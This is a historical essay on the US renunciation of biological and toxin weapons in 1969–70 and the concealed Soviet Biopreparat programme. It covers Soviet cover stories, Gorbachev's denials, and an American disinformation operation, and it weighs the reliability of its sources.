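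The departments disagreed about toxins. The State Department wanted to give them up entirely, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making them by any method. Laird's department would give up toxins grown in living cultures but wanted research into making toxins by chemical synthesis. David Packard, Laird's deputy, set out this position on 12 February 1970 and conceded that the United States did not yet know how to synthesize them. According to Meselson, Kissinger recommended the middle course to Nixon, who was staying at Key Biscayne, Florida.

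Meselson's paper *What Policy for Toxins?*, which the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists among the key documents, dealt mostly with military questions, such as the weight of artillery shells. It also had a section on the President's authority and credibility, which drew on a *Washington Post* editorial asking how the President could renounce one horror and then accept botulism. Meselson told Statecraft that Kissinger later assured him this was the only section that mattered to Nixon. That may be true, but it rests on Meselson's memory, decades later, of what Kissinger told him about a conversation Meselson did not attend. Meselson adds that Nixon did not think toxins mattered much anyway, which fits the Chiefs' lack of interest in most of them.

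Nixon rejected the middle course. National Security Decision Memorandum 44 (NSDM 44), dated 20 February, some days after he announced the decision, ended the production and stockpiling of toxins as weapons and their use in retaliation. It covered both toxins made in living cultures and those made by chemists. Only research for defence could continue.

Publicly, the White House gave a different explanation from the one Meselson remembers. It said that if the United States went on producing toxins, other countries could not know what its plants were making. The argument was sound, because making a toxin then required growing large quantities of bacteria in the same kind of tanks that a germ weapons factory uses. Shutting down Pine Bluff's production line would at least have made the plant look different. If Pine Bluff had stopped making germs in 1970 but gone on making toxins, the Army would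 have been keeping its promise, but a Soviet analyst would have seen the same buildings, deliveries and guards as before.

The proposal to allow only synthetic toxins would eventually have removed this difficulty, if chemists had succeeded in making them. But Meselson points out that once an army has used a toxin in battle, nobody can easily tell how it was made, so a promise to use only synthetic toxins would also have been hard to check in war.

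By early 1970 American officials had seen that a government that wants others to believe in its restraint may have to give up more than what it objects to, because a permitted activity can hide a related forbidden one. In this case, the United States gave up very little. The military hardly wanted the toxins, and the synthetic ones did not exist, so Nixon did not have to decide how much useful activity a country should sacrifice to make its promise easier to believe. His decision still gave foreigners no right to inspect American plants. It left fewer innocent explanations for a busy plant, but that would help only an observer who could see the plant.

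### Destroying the stocks

On 6 July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy every biological agent, toxin and associated weapon in the inventory, including 220 pounds of anthrax. He proposed to cut spending on biological research from about 20 million dollars a year to 10 million, and to transfer the laboratories at Fort Detrick and the factory at Pine Bluff to the health department.

Nixon's advisers wanted the destruction of the weapons to be public. DuBridge had written in December that good publicity would help preserve the belief that the new policy was real. Guhin went further and suggested inviting international observers, and perhaps setting up an international laboratory at Fort Detrick. These were sensible attempts to make the restraint a little easier for outsiders to verify, but an observer at Pine Bluff could confirm only that the Army had destroyed what it brought out, not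 that it had brought out everything.

The Army destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972, so the work ended between the dates that Leitenberg and Tucker give. The United States dismantled its military arsenal and gave up the factory that had filled it, which is much more than most governments have done without a treaty requiring it. The only known exception to the destruction was outside the military inventory.

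### The poisons the CIA kept

Since 1952 the CIA had worked with a secret group at Fort Detrick, the Special Operations Division, on poisons and germs for covert use, including in plans to assassinate foreign leaders. In September 1975 a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies under Frank Church revealed that the CIA had kept some of this material against Nixon's orders. The CIA's store included shellfish toxin and, according to a CIA inventory the committee printed, 100 grams of anthrax.

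The testimony suggests how this could happen. Helms, who had run the agency at the time, told the Church Committee that he thought all its biological weapons were at Fort Detrick. Thomas Karamessines, another former CIA official, had understood much the same, except that the agency's technical division might have had a small amount in its own custody. On 17 February 1970, days after Nixon's decision on toxins, Fort Detrick drew up an inventory of the toxins held by the Special Operations Division. A Defense Department witness told the committee that it came to just over two grams. The inventory covered only one building, so the official record did not show toxins stored elsewhere.

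Wampler writes that the germs and toxins in the CIA's store could have sickened or killed millions of people. That seems to be a count of theoretical doses, since the CIA had collected them for use against individuals. The store held 100 grams of anthrax, about a thousandth of what the Army had declared for destruction. The United States could not have fought a biological war with that amount, so in military terms the renunciation was real.

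As a matter of trust, the episode was much worse. Nixon had given an order, and part of his own government had disobeyed it for five years. If the Soviet ambassador had asked in 1972 whether the United States still had any biological weapons, Nixon could have said no in good faith and been wrong. Such a promise therefore depends on a government's control over its own agencies as well as on its leader's sincerity, and a foreign rival can see neither. The store came to light because American investigators could demand files and question officials under oath, which no foreign government could have done. Such revelations may have affected Soviet thinking, but they came too late to explain the expansion that Moscow had approved in 1971.

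### Research into attack, for the sake of defence

Nixon's written policy, NSDM 35, also allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological weapons for the sake of defence. This reasoning dated from the start of the programme, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote to President Roosevelt in April 1942 that "no proper defense can be prepared without a thorough study of means of offense". Stimson also recommended putting the work under a civilian agency, partly so that the public would not suspect the War Department of planning to use germs offensively, and Roosevelt agreed. A pharmaceutical executive directed the new agency, whose first task was to find protection against attack. Within about two years the Army had taken over the whole programme and was building a factory in Indiana to fill bombs.

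Stimson was right, but people can use his sentence to justify almost anything short of a stockpile. The history of his own agency shows how quickly the purpose can change.

Openness could have limited the damage, and for a time it seemed possible. In July 1970 Guhin told Kissinger that nobody clearly understood whether the defensive programme needed any secret research, and cited Kissinger's own statements as part of the evidence. The first annual review found only one programme that might need secrecy. It dealt with warning systems, which an enemy might evade if he knew how they worked. Making the rest of the defensive programme public would have given foreign governments far more evidence than any announcement, but secret biological research continued.

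The consequences became public on 4 September 2001, when the *New York Times* journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad described secret projects under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. The projects included a Pentagon plan to engineer a potentially more dangerous form of anthrax. Wampler notes that some people in the government had feared the projects might violate the 1972 treaty.

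Officials said the projects were defensive and that the treaty allowed them. Russian scientists had already reported making a modified strain of anthrax, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether the vaccine it was giving American soldiers would work against it. This is a serious defence, since the treaty permits work to protect soldiers, and it was better for the Pentagon than for an enemy to discover any weakness in the vaccine. The reports also did not describe any plan to stockpile weapons.

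The critics' objection held even if the officials were telling the truth. If American intelligence had found a secret Russian project to engineer a more dangerous anthrax, few people in Washington would have accepted a Russian assurance that it was only for testing a vaccine. By doing such work in secret, the United States asked other countries to rely on its intentions, which it had tried to avoid asking of them in 1970 when it gave up toxins. Two months before the newspaper report, the Bush administration had also rejected the draft verification protocol. Its reasons included doubts that anyone could verify compliance, a wish to protect commercial secrets, and concern about the effect on its own biodefence research.

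## What the Soviet Union built and how it hid it

In the late 1960s the Soviet high command seems to have been about as unenthusiastic about biological weapons as the American armed services were. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes the programme at that time as small compared with the nuclear, chemical and missile programmes, and no longer making significant advances. Igor Domaradskij, later a senior scientist at Biopreparat, claimed that the generals had considered ending it. Instead, the government expanded it in the 1970s and 1980s into what Zilinskas calls by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme in the world. Most of its workers were not officially allowed to know its purpose.

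### The parts of the programme

The Ministry of Defence ran the oldest part of the programme through the Fifteenth Directorate of the General Staff. Its institute at Kirov had led Soviet research on biological weapons since the 1950s. Another, near Zagorsk, studied viruses, and one in Sverdlovsk mass-produced agents until the 1979 accident. Production then moved to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The ministry tested its weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. According to Leitenberg's CISSM lecture, the generals were unenthusiastic about the expansion, and their own institutes still partly used older methods of selecting strains.

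Biopreparat's job was to apply the new genetics. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the memoir of its former deputy director Ken Alibek, describes it as the state pharmaceutical agency, whose primary function was to develop and produce weapons. It had four main research institutes. The institute at Obolensk worked on bacteria, the one at Koltsovo in Siberia, later called Vector, on viruses, and the one at Lyubuchany on the immune system. Pasechnik directed the fourth, in Leningrad. Biopreparat also owned the Stepnogorsk factory.

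Five institutes of the Ministry of Agriculture worked on diseases of livestock and crops under the code name Ekologiya. The Ministry of Health contributed its network of anti-plague institutes, and one of its directorates studied substances that Leitenberg thinks it may have intended for assassinations. Institutes of the Academy of Sciences did supporting research. The KGB, the secret police, had its own poisons programme outside Biopreparat.

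Accounts of Biopreparat's founding give either 1973 or April 1974. Zilinskas quotes the director of a Moscow institute that took part, who said that the party and the government issued three joint decrees on the work, in 1973, 1981 and 1985. The two dates may not conflict, since a 1973 decree could have led to an organisation that started up the following spring, but outsiders can't check because the decree is still secret. Either way, the Soviet government created Biopreparat after signing the Convention and before it came into force in March 1975. When the government ratified the Convention in February 1975, it said it had nothing to declare because it had no biological weapons.

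### How large it was

Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony submitted to the House of Representatives, counts 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production, plus the test island. Alibek wrote of more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) puts the number at about 50, including centres that did only part of their work for the programme.

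The agreement between the three counts is weaker evidence than it seems, because they don't cover quite the same things. In his earlier lecture, Leitenberg listed five principal Biopreparat sites and forty other Biopreparat sites, which would account for nearly all of his later total without including any ministry sites. The counts probably also share informants. Alibek briefed American officials at length after he fled to the United States in 1992, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed many of his former colleagues. Still, Western aid programmes later gave foreigners access to the Biopreparat and agriculture sites, so that part of the count is fairly reliable.

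Vector, a single institute in the network, employed 4,200 people, according to Leitenberg's lecture. If the other sites averaged even a quarter of that, the whole network had tens of thousands of employees. This is only a rough guess, and many of them would have been guards, cleaners and clerks.

Capacity is harder to estimate because much of it was in "mobilization" plants, which the government kept in reserve for wartime production. Leitenberg testified that there were at least seven or eight of these plants, and that together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving the order. This estimate assumes that war with the United States seemed close. In peacetime, such a plant did not have to contain any weapons.

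Alibek also says that the army already had hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox in storage sites, some of them close to Moscow. If he is right, the Soviet stock of anthrax was well over a thousand times as large as the 220 pounds that Laird listed for destruction in 1970. Alibek had run one of the largest Soviet production plants, so he was well placed to judge what the factories could make, but less so to know how much the army was storing. The army's main sites have never been open to an independent count.

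Alibek also writes that by 1988 Biopreparat was developing a new biological weapon every year, which is hard to reconcile with other figures. According to a May 1990 memorandum to Gorbachev, which Leitenberg quotes, the Defence Ministry had twelve types of agent with the means to use them by 1985. Leitenberg's own total for 1990 is thirteen, which would mean one addition in five years. The memorandum may have understated the total, since it was misleading in other ways, and Alibek may have been counting weapons that his scientists had developed but the army had not yet accepted.

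### Two cover stories

Soviet leaders were secretive about these weapons even before the treaty. In February 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov, the defence minister, said in a speech that the country was fully prepared to use gas and germs against an enemy who used them first. According to Zilinskas, the other leaders considered this a gross indiscretion, because in their propaganda only ruthless capitalist states had such weapons. After 1972 they also had a legal reason for secrecy, and a much larger programme to hide.

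Leitenberg's lecture explains that Biopreparat used two cover stories at once, which officials called legends. The open legend was that an institute did civilian work. About 15 per cent of its work was in fact civilian, and the institute did it to have something to tell the local population. Employees who needed to know more were given the closed legend, that the institute was secretly developing defences against biological attack. Only people with a further clearance, known as F, were told that the work was for attack.

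The closed legend, that the institutes were working on defence against a germ attack, was cleverer than the open one. Staff could see that the open legend was incomplete, because a civilian laboratory has no obvious need for secret police. The closed legend explained the guards, the dangerous microbes and the order to keep quiet, and it gave scientists with doubts an honourable reason to carry on. It would also have been a useful story for foreigners who found out too much, because the Convention permits defensive work.

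The closed legend was believable because the Soviet Union did real defensive work. Zilinskas reports that Soviet scientists worked on attack and defence at the same time, often in the same institutions. The military scientists who worked at Kirov had developed an anthrax vaccine for farm animals before the war, and as the state vaccinated more of its herds, recorded anthrax deaths among farm animals fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. One official aim of the defensive programme was to assess how much damage an enemy's agents might cause, and scientists could hardly do that without studying how to attack. American officials had allowed research into offensive aspects for the same reason. The closed legend's code name, the Fifth Problem, also covered work at the Military Medical Academy in Leningrad that Leitenberg thinks was probably only defensive.

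At Vector, about 30 of the 4,200 employees had F clearance. This is the best single measure of how tightly officials held the secret, but it covers only those who had permission to know, and many others may have guessed. Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, said that a person would have to be a babe in arms not to understand what the work was for. He was senior and speaking afterwards, so he may have overestimated how much was obvious to a technician who saw only one step of an experiment. But a scientist asked to make a microbe resist the usual medicines surely had grounds for suspicion. The legends, or cover stories, probably worked less by fooling such people than by giving them an answer they could accept without asking again.

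Everyday routines supported the cover stories. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses. Each had two KGB departments, the First and the Second, which handled security and all communications and kept the records, including scientists' own results and the books of production recipes. Alibek, an army colonel, never wore his uniform, and he carried two versions of his internal passport, one showing his rank and the other describing him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat. He and his colleagues called the weapons "products" and the Defence Ministry "the Customer".

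Officials also kept the treaty from most of the staff. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the Convention had come into force but did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires states to destroy what they have. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty. The claim is convenient for them, but *Pravda*'s omission supports it. Scientists at the military institutes did hear of the treaty, but were assured that the Americans were breaking it.

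Foreign visitors could meet Soviet scientists at an institute involved in the programme without learning much about it. On 6 October 1989, a few weeks before Pasechnik defected, a delegation from the American academy of sciences met Soviet colleagues at the Shemyakin Institute in Moscow to discuss the control of biological weapons (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). A later director of the institute told an interviewer that it was among the principal bodies that had carried out the three decrees, though he described the work as a matter of the country's biosecurity.

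### What officials told one another

Much of what historians know about the leadership comes from Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official who never defected. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007), the catalogue of his archive at Stanford University, records that he designed missiles in Ukraine before joining the Committee's defence industry department in 1974. He later worked on arms control, where the Soviet position was settled by the Five, a group made up of the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the Military-Industrial Commission and the Central Committee. He kept notes and copies of what he saw. He died in 2001, and the Hoover Institution acquired the papers the next year.

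The papers refer to biological weapons as "special problems", so an agenda would not have revealed the subject to anyone who didn't know what the phrase meant. Leitenberg says that a handful of people in the Fifteenth Directorate, the Military-Industrial Commission and the Central Committee staff made policy, and that nobody else in the government supervised them.

By November 1986 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was discussing the biological weapons programme. Negotiators were making progress on a treaty against chemical weapons, and the leaders saw that it might bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants. To remove evidence, they planned to destroy the stockpiled biological weapons and the machines for filling them within eighteen months, but to keep the rest of the programme. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat then obtained one extension after another. According to Leitenberg's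 testimony, the destruction apparently began only late in 1989, about three years after the order. Throughout this time the government repeated the closed legend to other parties to the Convention, telling them that it had only a defensive programme.

A dispute in January 1990 shows how the secret survived among officials who knew part of it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) summarises the documents. On 5 January the Foreign Ministry sent fifteen people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected. He said that there had been no accident at the military compound, and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet position that the country had never had biological weapons. The next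 day Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee officials, one of them Kataev, added that Karpov should not have circulated it and had "no right to disclose" such information.

The diplomats knew enough to want a little more openness, but they could not get the military to accept it even in a secret draft. Karpov knew by that May that the official denials were false, because he told Alibek so. Yazov kept to the cover story even in his secret memorandum to colleagues. Historians therefore cannot assume that a top-secret Soviet paper was truthful.

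### What Gorbachev knew when he denied it

The British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered their governments' formal accusation on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg's testimony dates this to mid-March, but the catalogue of Kataev's papers lists notes of the ambassadors' meeting under 14 May. The next day, at Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent a letter about the programme to him and to Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister.

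Gorbachev had asked what his government was doing, and Zaikov replied by letter. Hoffman says that Zaikov put a very selective spin on the programme's history. According to Leitenberg's lecture, Zaikov told Gorbachev what the country had, but mixed in some disinformation and claimed that the United States was doing the same. From that day, however, Gorbachev knew that the programme existed.

It is less certain how much Gorbachev knew before the letter. Hoffman considers his earlier role unclear, but Leitenberg, who also used Kataev's papers, writes that Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme. The discussions of 1986 support Leitenberg, since Gorbachev was already General Secretary and it would be odd if the Politburo had planned to destroy a whole class of weapons without telling him why. But Gorbachev could have known that a stockpile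 existed and still known little about Biopreparat's research. In his lecture, Leitenberg names Gorbachev as one of four men who knew everything, but also says that the KGB controlled all the information Gorbachev received and that the military lied to him. These claims cannot both be quite right. It seems more likely that Gorbachev knew for years that the illegal programme existed but never had a full and honest description of it.

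Gorbachev's denials were false whichever of these views is correct. According to Leitenberg's testimony, American and British leaders, ministers or ambassadors pressed him or Shevardnadze to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. In the lecture's summary, Gorbachev first said that he did not know but would find out, then that the Soviet Union had no such weapons, and that he had heard the Americans did. The Spectator (1993) reported only his milder answer, that he would look into it. Even that was misleading after 15 May 1990, because he had already asked Zaikov and been told. In April 1991 he also received a message from John Major, the British prime minister, with an annex on the Soviet programme.

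Shevardnadze behaved similarly. On 17 May, two days after Zaikov's letter, James Baker, the American secretary of state, raised the subject in Shevardnadze's limousine on the way to a monastery in Zagorsk, the town near the army's virus institute. Baker recalled him replying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". At the end of July a group of officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's answer, and on 1 August he told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze later hinted at the episode in his memoirs, writing that lying is always unproductive.

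Leitenberg's explanation is that Gorbachev was then at his weakest. The Soviet alliance in Europe was collapsing, food was short in the cities, the Baltic republics wanted independence, and he had come to depend on hardliners in the army and the KGB. This is a better explanation for why he did not stop the programme than for why he denied it, but the two are connected, because if he had admitted to the weapons he would have had to get rid of them. Boris Yeltsin admitted to them in 1992 but still could not control the people in charge. He complained to Western governments that officials were stonewalling his deputies' attempts to find out what was happening.

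### What the witnesses could know

This evidence leaves large gaps. Zilinskas writes that every contemporary document about the offensive programme remains classified, and that none of the military officers and officials who ran it has spoken about it except to deny it. Among the documents, Kataev's papers are an exception, but they do not fill the main gap, the original decision to expand the programme. Garthoff looked for an earlier secret decree of 1967 on chemical and biological weapons, but found only a reference to it in the index of files that were still closed.

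Kataev is valuable as a source mainly because he kept papers from the time, which nobody had revised for Western readers. They are strongest on what officials wrote to one another in 1989 and 1990. He is limited as a source because he was a missile engineer who dealt with biology mainly when it came up in arms control, and because he took part in the concealment and chose which papers to keep. The archive catalogue lists several of the biological papers among those on chemical weapons talks. One of these entries, a report to Gorbachev on "chemical weapons" dated 15 May 1990, is probably Zaikov's letter under the wrong description.

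Defectors could describe the work itself, which no such paper describes. Pasechnik had directed an institute, and Alibek had run a factory before he helped to manage the whole organisation. But Biopreparat's managers were not cleared for high-level decisions, and their knowledge of these often came from casual conversations with military colleagues. Alibek writes that he could learn more over a cigarette in the corridor than from a month of memoranda. The defectors' evidence about the programme's founding is even less direct. Pasechnik described a memorandum of 1970 or 1971 that had urged the leadership to use the new biology for weapons, but he had never read it and had learned its contents from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

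The same limit helps in judging Alibek's most disputed claim. *Biohazard* opens in 1988 with three colonels asking him how long it would take to prepare agents for SS-18 intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg replies that the story does not appear in Alibek's debriefings, that American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed, and that work on it had begun in the 1970s and stalled. Alibek may have described the meeting accurately but been wrong to think it had any result. By his own account, he had never before met anyone from the colonels' unit, and Biopreparat paid little attention to deployment. His testimony is more reliable on laboratories and offices than on war plans. He was also selling a book that warned of a coming danger, so his most alarming claims need support from other sources.

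Many former scientists have given interviews, so historians can compare their accounts. Nearly all of them, though, worked in the ostensibly civilian part of the programme. Zilinskas pointed out in a 2005 article that the Defence Ministry's part, which he thought larger and more important, remained unknown to outsiders. Biopreparat, the civilian part, had far more sites, so he must have meant larger in some other way, which nobody outside can measure. Interviews with soldiers have helped little. Between 1990 and 1993 American researchers questioned retired Soviet planners at length about strategy, but Zilinskas found that neither "biology" nor "biological" appears in the two volumes that resulted.

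The evidence is good on Biopreparat's institutes and on the lies of 1990, but poor on the army's plans and the reasons for the original decision. The Russian government has done nothing to improve it. Zilinskas reports that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have said the Soviet programme was strictly defensive, which is what the KGB told scientists without F clearance. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military institutes were still closed to foreigners.

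## Did Soviet leaders disbelieve the renunciation, and did it matter?

Tucker and Mahan, in their study of Nixon's decision, report that Soviet officials thought the renunciation was a hoax. That disbelief could explain the expansion of the Soviet programme only if the few men who set policy also disbelieved Nixon and expanded the programme for that reason. There is good evidence that scientists and soldiers disbelieved him, but the evidence about the leaders is thin, and some of it suggests they knew that the Americans had stopped.

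### What the scientists and soldiers thought

Tucker and Mahan took the hoax claim from the memoir by Alibek and Handelman. "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement," Alibek writes, adding that he and his colleagues thought the Americans were only hiding their work better. But Alibek was about nineteen in November 1969 and joined Biopreparat in 1975, straight from medical school, so he could not have seen how officials reacted to the announcement. He is a good witness to what people in the programme believed after he joined.

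Their suspicions were understandable. After 1969 a small Army medical unit began work at Fort Detrick, officially on defence, and it seemed to grow every year. Some of the old weapons scientists joined it, including Bill Patrick, who had run weapons development there. Soviet analysts also read press reports and congressional transcripts in which prominent Americans voiced the same suspicions. Alibek admits that Soviet intelligence never produced concrete evidence of offensive work. He and his colleagues took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, perhaps because they worked behind a false civilian front themselves.

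Zilinskas reports that all the former scientists from secret laboratories whom he and Leitenberg interviewed had been required to attend KGB briefings. Officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were biased and appealed crudely to patriotism. According to the CISSM lecture, the officers never presented any evidence.

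A government that trusted Nixon completely but still wanted the weapons would have given the same briefings, because few people would willingly spend their careers working on plague to gain an advantage over a country that had disarmed.

Some soldiers seem to have doubted the renunciation more strongly than the scientists did. In December 1991 Alibek toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. At Pine Bluff a Defence Ministry colonel shouted for the bus to stop, ran to a water tower and climbed to the top to inspect it, while the American escorts tried not to laugh. He may have been putting on a show for his superiors, but it seems more likely that he expected to find something.

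### What the leaders thought

The same tour changed Alibek's mind. In the memoir with Handelman, he concludes that the top leaders had known the truth from the start, and that nothing serious remained of the American programme after Nixon ended it. He reasons that Soviet intelligence was among the best in the world and had found nothing, and that the leaders needed the fiction to give people like him a sense of urgency. Anyone who cites Alibek as evidence that Soviet officials thought the renunciation a hoax should therefore add that he later exempted the top leaders. This later view is also an inference, because he had no access to what they said in private.

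Zilinskas likewise argues that the heads of the intelligence services would have known that the United States had given up its biological weapons, because they could read the raw reports, but would not necessarily have told anyone else. He notes that the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures for American forces, and that the generals passed these on to the Politburo to win money for weapons. If so, the politicians might not have known what the intelligence chiefs knew. But the raw reports also included false ones that American agencies had planted, so even the intelligence chiefs might have been wrong.

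The Soviet government accepted an American invitation to visit former weapons buildings that the National Cancer Institute was taking over, although historians sometimes cite its reaction to the invitation as a sign of disbelief. The health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three other officials made the visit in August 1972. Nicholas Wade, who covered it for *Science*, reported that Petrovsky complained afterwards of its "superficiality". The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the buildings much as the Army had left them. Wade wondered whether they suspected that offensive research was still going on.

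Soviet leaders may have disbelieved the renunciation, but their coolness is weak evidence that they did. A minister who thought his hosts were lying would have come away unimpressed, but so might one whose government was planning to break the treaty, since praising American openness would have invited a request to see Soviet laboratories in return. Petrovsky may also have known little about the plans. In any case, if the Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, he arrived about eight months too late to affect its decision.

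Arkady Shevchenko, the Soviet diplomat who defected, gives the most direct account of the leadership. In the CISSM lecture, Leitenberg cites him on the attitudes of Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, and of the Defence Ministry, and sums up Soviet conduct as "pure cynical deception". If that is right, the leaders signed the treaty intending to break it, but this does not show whether they believed Nixon. They may have planned to cheat because they thought the United States had stopped, or because they thought it was cheating too.

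Soviet leaders may never have studied Nixon's statement or decided whether to believe it. Several of them had reasons to want the programme whether or not he was telling the truth, and they would have gained little by finding out.

### The operation that told Moscow the programme continued

American agencies gave Soviet leaders a reason to disbelieve Nixon. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the Army tried to mislead Soviet intelligence officers and defence scientists about American work on chemical and biological weapons. The CISSM lecture dates the chemical part of this deception, Operation Shocker, to 1964 and mentions that it included some documents on botulinum toxin. In his testimony, Leitenberg dates the whole effort from 1965.

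For the biological part, the Americans used Polyakov, their spy inside the GRU. Blakemore, writing for History.com, describes him as the Americans' most trusted source on the Soviet military for nearly 25 years, under the code name TOP HAT. He and others misled Moscow about which microbes the United States had chosen for its weapons. This was an ordinary wartime trick used in peacetime. It could make Soviet scientists waste money, and it broke no promise an American president had made.

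After November 1969 the FBI and Army operators also began telling Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme, while Nixon was trying to persuade the world that he had ended it. Leitenberg testified that nobody outside supervised the operators and that other American agencies did not know what they were doing. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history, call the deception "a horrendous mistake".

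The accounts differ on who delivered the new message. Garthoff says it was Polyakov, while Leitenberg's testimony mentions only "a double agent". The lecture names Polyakov in connection with the earlier deception about microbes but does not say who delivered the later claim of a continuing programme. The difference matters a little, because a trusted officer's report would have carried more weight than the same story from a minor source.

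The operation ended almost by accident. According to the CISSM lecture, the FBI briefed a State Department group about it in mid-1971, when the first agreement to limit nuclear missiles was near. One person there understood the danger and told the National Security Council. The CIA then learned of the operation, which stopped that summer. Leitenberg's later testimony puts the discovery in early 1971 but gives the same time for the operation's end. Kissinger, who had signed the directive ending the American biological weapons programme, chaired the committee that was supposed to oversee all covert operations, but some of the FBI's escaped its oversight.

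Leitenberg does not know whether the operators closed the channel with a final message or simply stopped using it. If they stopped without explanation, the last thing Moscow heard was that the American programme continued. A correction would have invited Soviet officers to ask why their source had been wrong and whether he was still working for them. American officials rediscovered the affair only after Pasechnik defected in 1989, when a remark of his prompted a CIA study of what the Soviets had thought after 1969.

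### How far a false report can move a suspicious reader

Bayes's rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, helps to show what effect such a report might have had. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a Soviet analyst in late 1969 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States has stopped making biological weapons. He then reads Nixon's announcement. He thinks a government that had really stopped would make such an announcement 90 per cent of the time, and a government hiding a programme would do so 60 per cent of the time, as a cover.

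The calculation is easier with 1,000 imaginary cases that look the same to him. The United States has stopped in 200 of them and makes the announcement in 180 of those. It has not stopped in the other 800 and makes the announcement in 480. He is therefore in one of 660 cases with an announcement, and it is true in 180 of them:

0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 = 27 per cent

The announcement has raised his belief by only seven points, because he thinks a liar would probably have said the same thing.

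Suppose a spy then falsely reports that the programme continues. The analyst considers such a report five times as likely if the programme continues as if it has ended. Say he would expect it in half of the 480 cases where the announcement is a cover and in a tenth of the 180 where it is true. That leaves 240 cases with a hidden programme and 18 without one, so the chance that the announcement is true is 18 in 258, or 7 per cent. The analyst now thinks it less likely that the programme has ended than he did before the President's statement.

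The result depends heavily on how far the analyst trusts the spy. If he knows that his own service likes alarming news and would pass on such a report almost regardless of the facts, he might think the report only 1.2 times as likely if the programme continues as if it has stopped. His belief then falls only from 27 to 24 per cent. His starting point also matters. An analyst who began with an 80 per cent belief that the Americans had stopped would rise to 86 per cent after the announcement and fall to 55 per cent after the trusted spy's report, still slightly inclined to believe Nixon.

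A change in belief also does not necessarily change a decision. The first analyst already thought the Americans were more likely than not to be cheating before he heard from the spy. If his government would expand its programme whenever it held that belief, the spy's report made no difference to policy. The report would have mattered to a government that was close to trusting Nixon, or to one that wanted to be nearly certain of American cheating before it spent the money. To show that the FBI's operation mattered, a historian has to show how the Soviet government was making its decision, as well as what it believed.

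### Garthoff, Leitenberg and the dates

Garthoff's main evidence that the deception mattered is its timing, particularly that Soviet work intensified in January 1973. But the sources disagree about when the Soviet government decided to expand that work, so the timing is uncertain.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 to mid-1971 | American agencies send false reports of a continuing programme | Leitenberg |
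| 1970 or early 1971 | Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, urges the Central Committee to use the new biology for weapons | Zilinskas |
| 1971 | A secret edict gives priority to military biotechnology | Zilinskas |
| End of 1971 | The Central Committee approves a massive expansion | Leitenberg |
| 1972 | Ovchinnikov asks the Defence Ministry for support | Alibek and Handelman |
| January and June 1973 | The Defence Ministry and then the Central Committee issue the orders behind the new Fifteenth Directorate | Zilinskas |
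| 1973 | Brezhnev signs a secret decree that launches the genetic weapons programme | Alibek and Handelman |

These dates may describe stages of one long decision, with approval in principle in 1971 and the money and offices in 1973. Zilinskas places the decision "sometime during 1969–1971", a range that includes months before Nixon's announcement. But he also thinks Ovchinnikov's memorandum helped bring the decision about, so it probably came in 1971.

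On that dating, the false reports reached Moscow while officials were still deciding. If the decision came in 1973, the reports had ended at least eighteen months earlier, but they could still have had an effect because, as far as anyone knows, nobody had corrected them. The dates are therefore consistent with Garthoff's argument but do little to support it, since the same years also brought Ovchinnikov's campaign, rapid advances in genetics and a crisis on the Chinese border, which may also have influenced the decision.

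Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff and Foreign Ministry officials, and with senior scientists and managers from the weapons programme. He also noted that Soviet intelligence never identified where in the United States the supposed secret work was being done. In the CISSM lecture he adds that no informant had heard of the American operation, and that none of the accounts of the scientists' 1971 memorandum mentions it.

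This silence is weaker evidence than it seems. Soviet officials who believed the reports would not have known that there was an American operation, only that a good source said the Americans were still working on biological weapons. An intelligence service that valued the source would have told very few people about him. Scientists asking for laboratories would have written about genetics rather than a spy's reports. The party papers that Leitenberg obtained date from 1986 to 1992, long after officials had stopped needing to justify the programme. His interviews with the Politburo's staff are better evidence, although they depend on memories at least two decades old.

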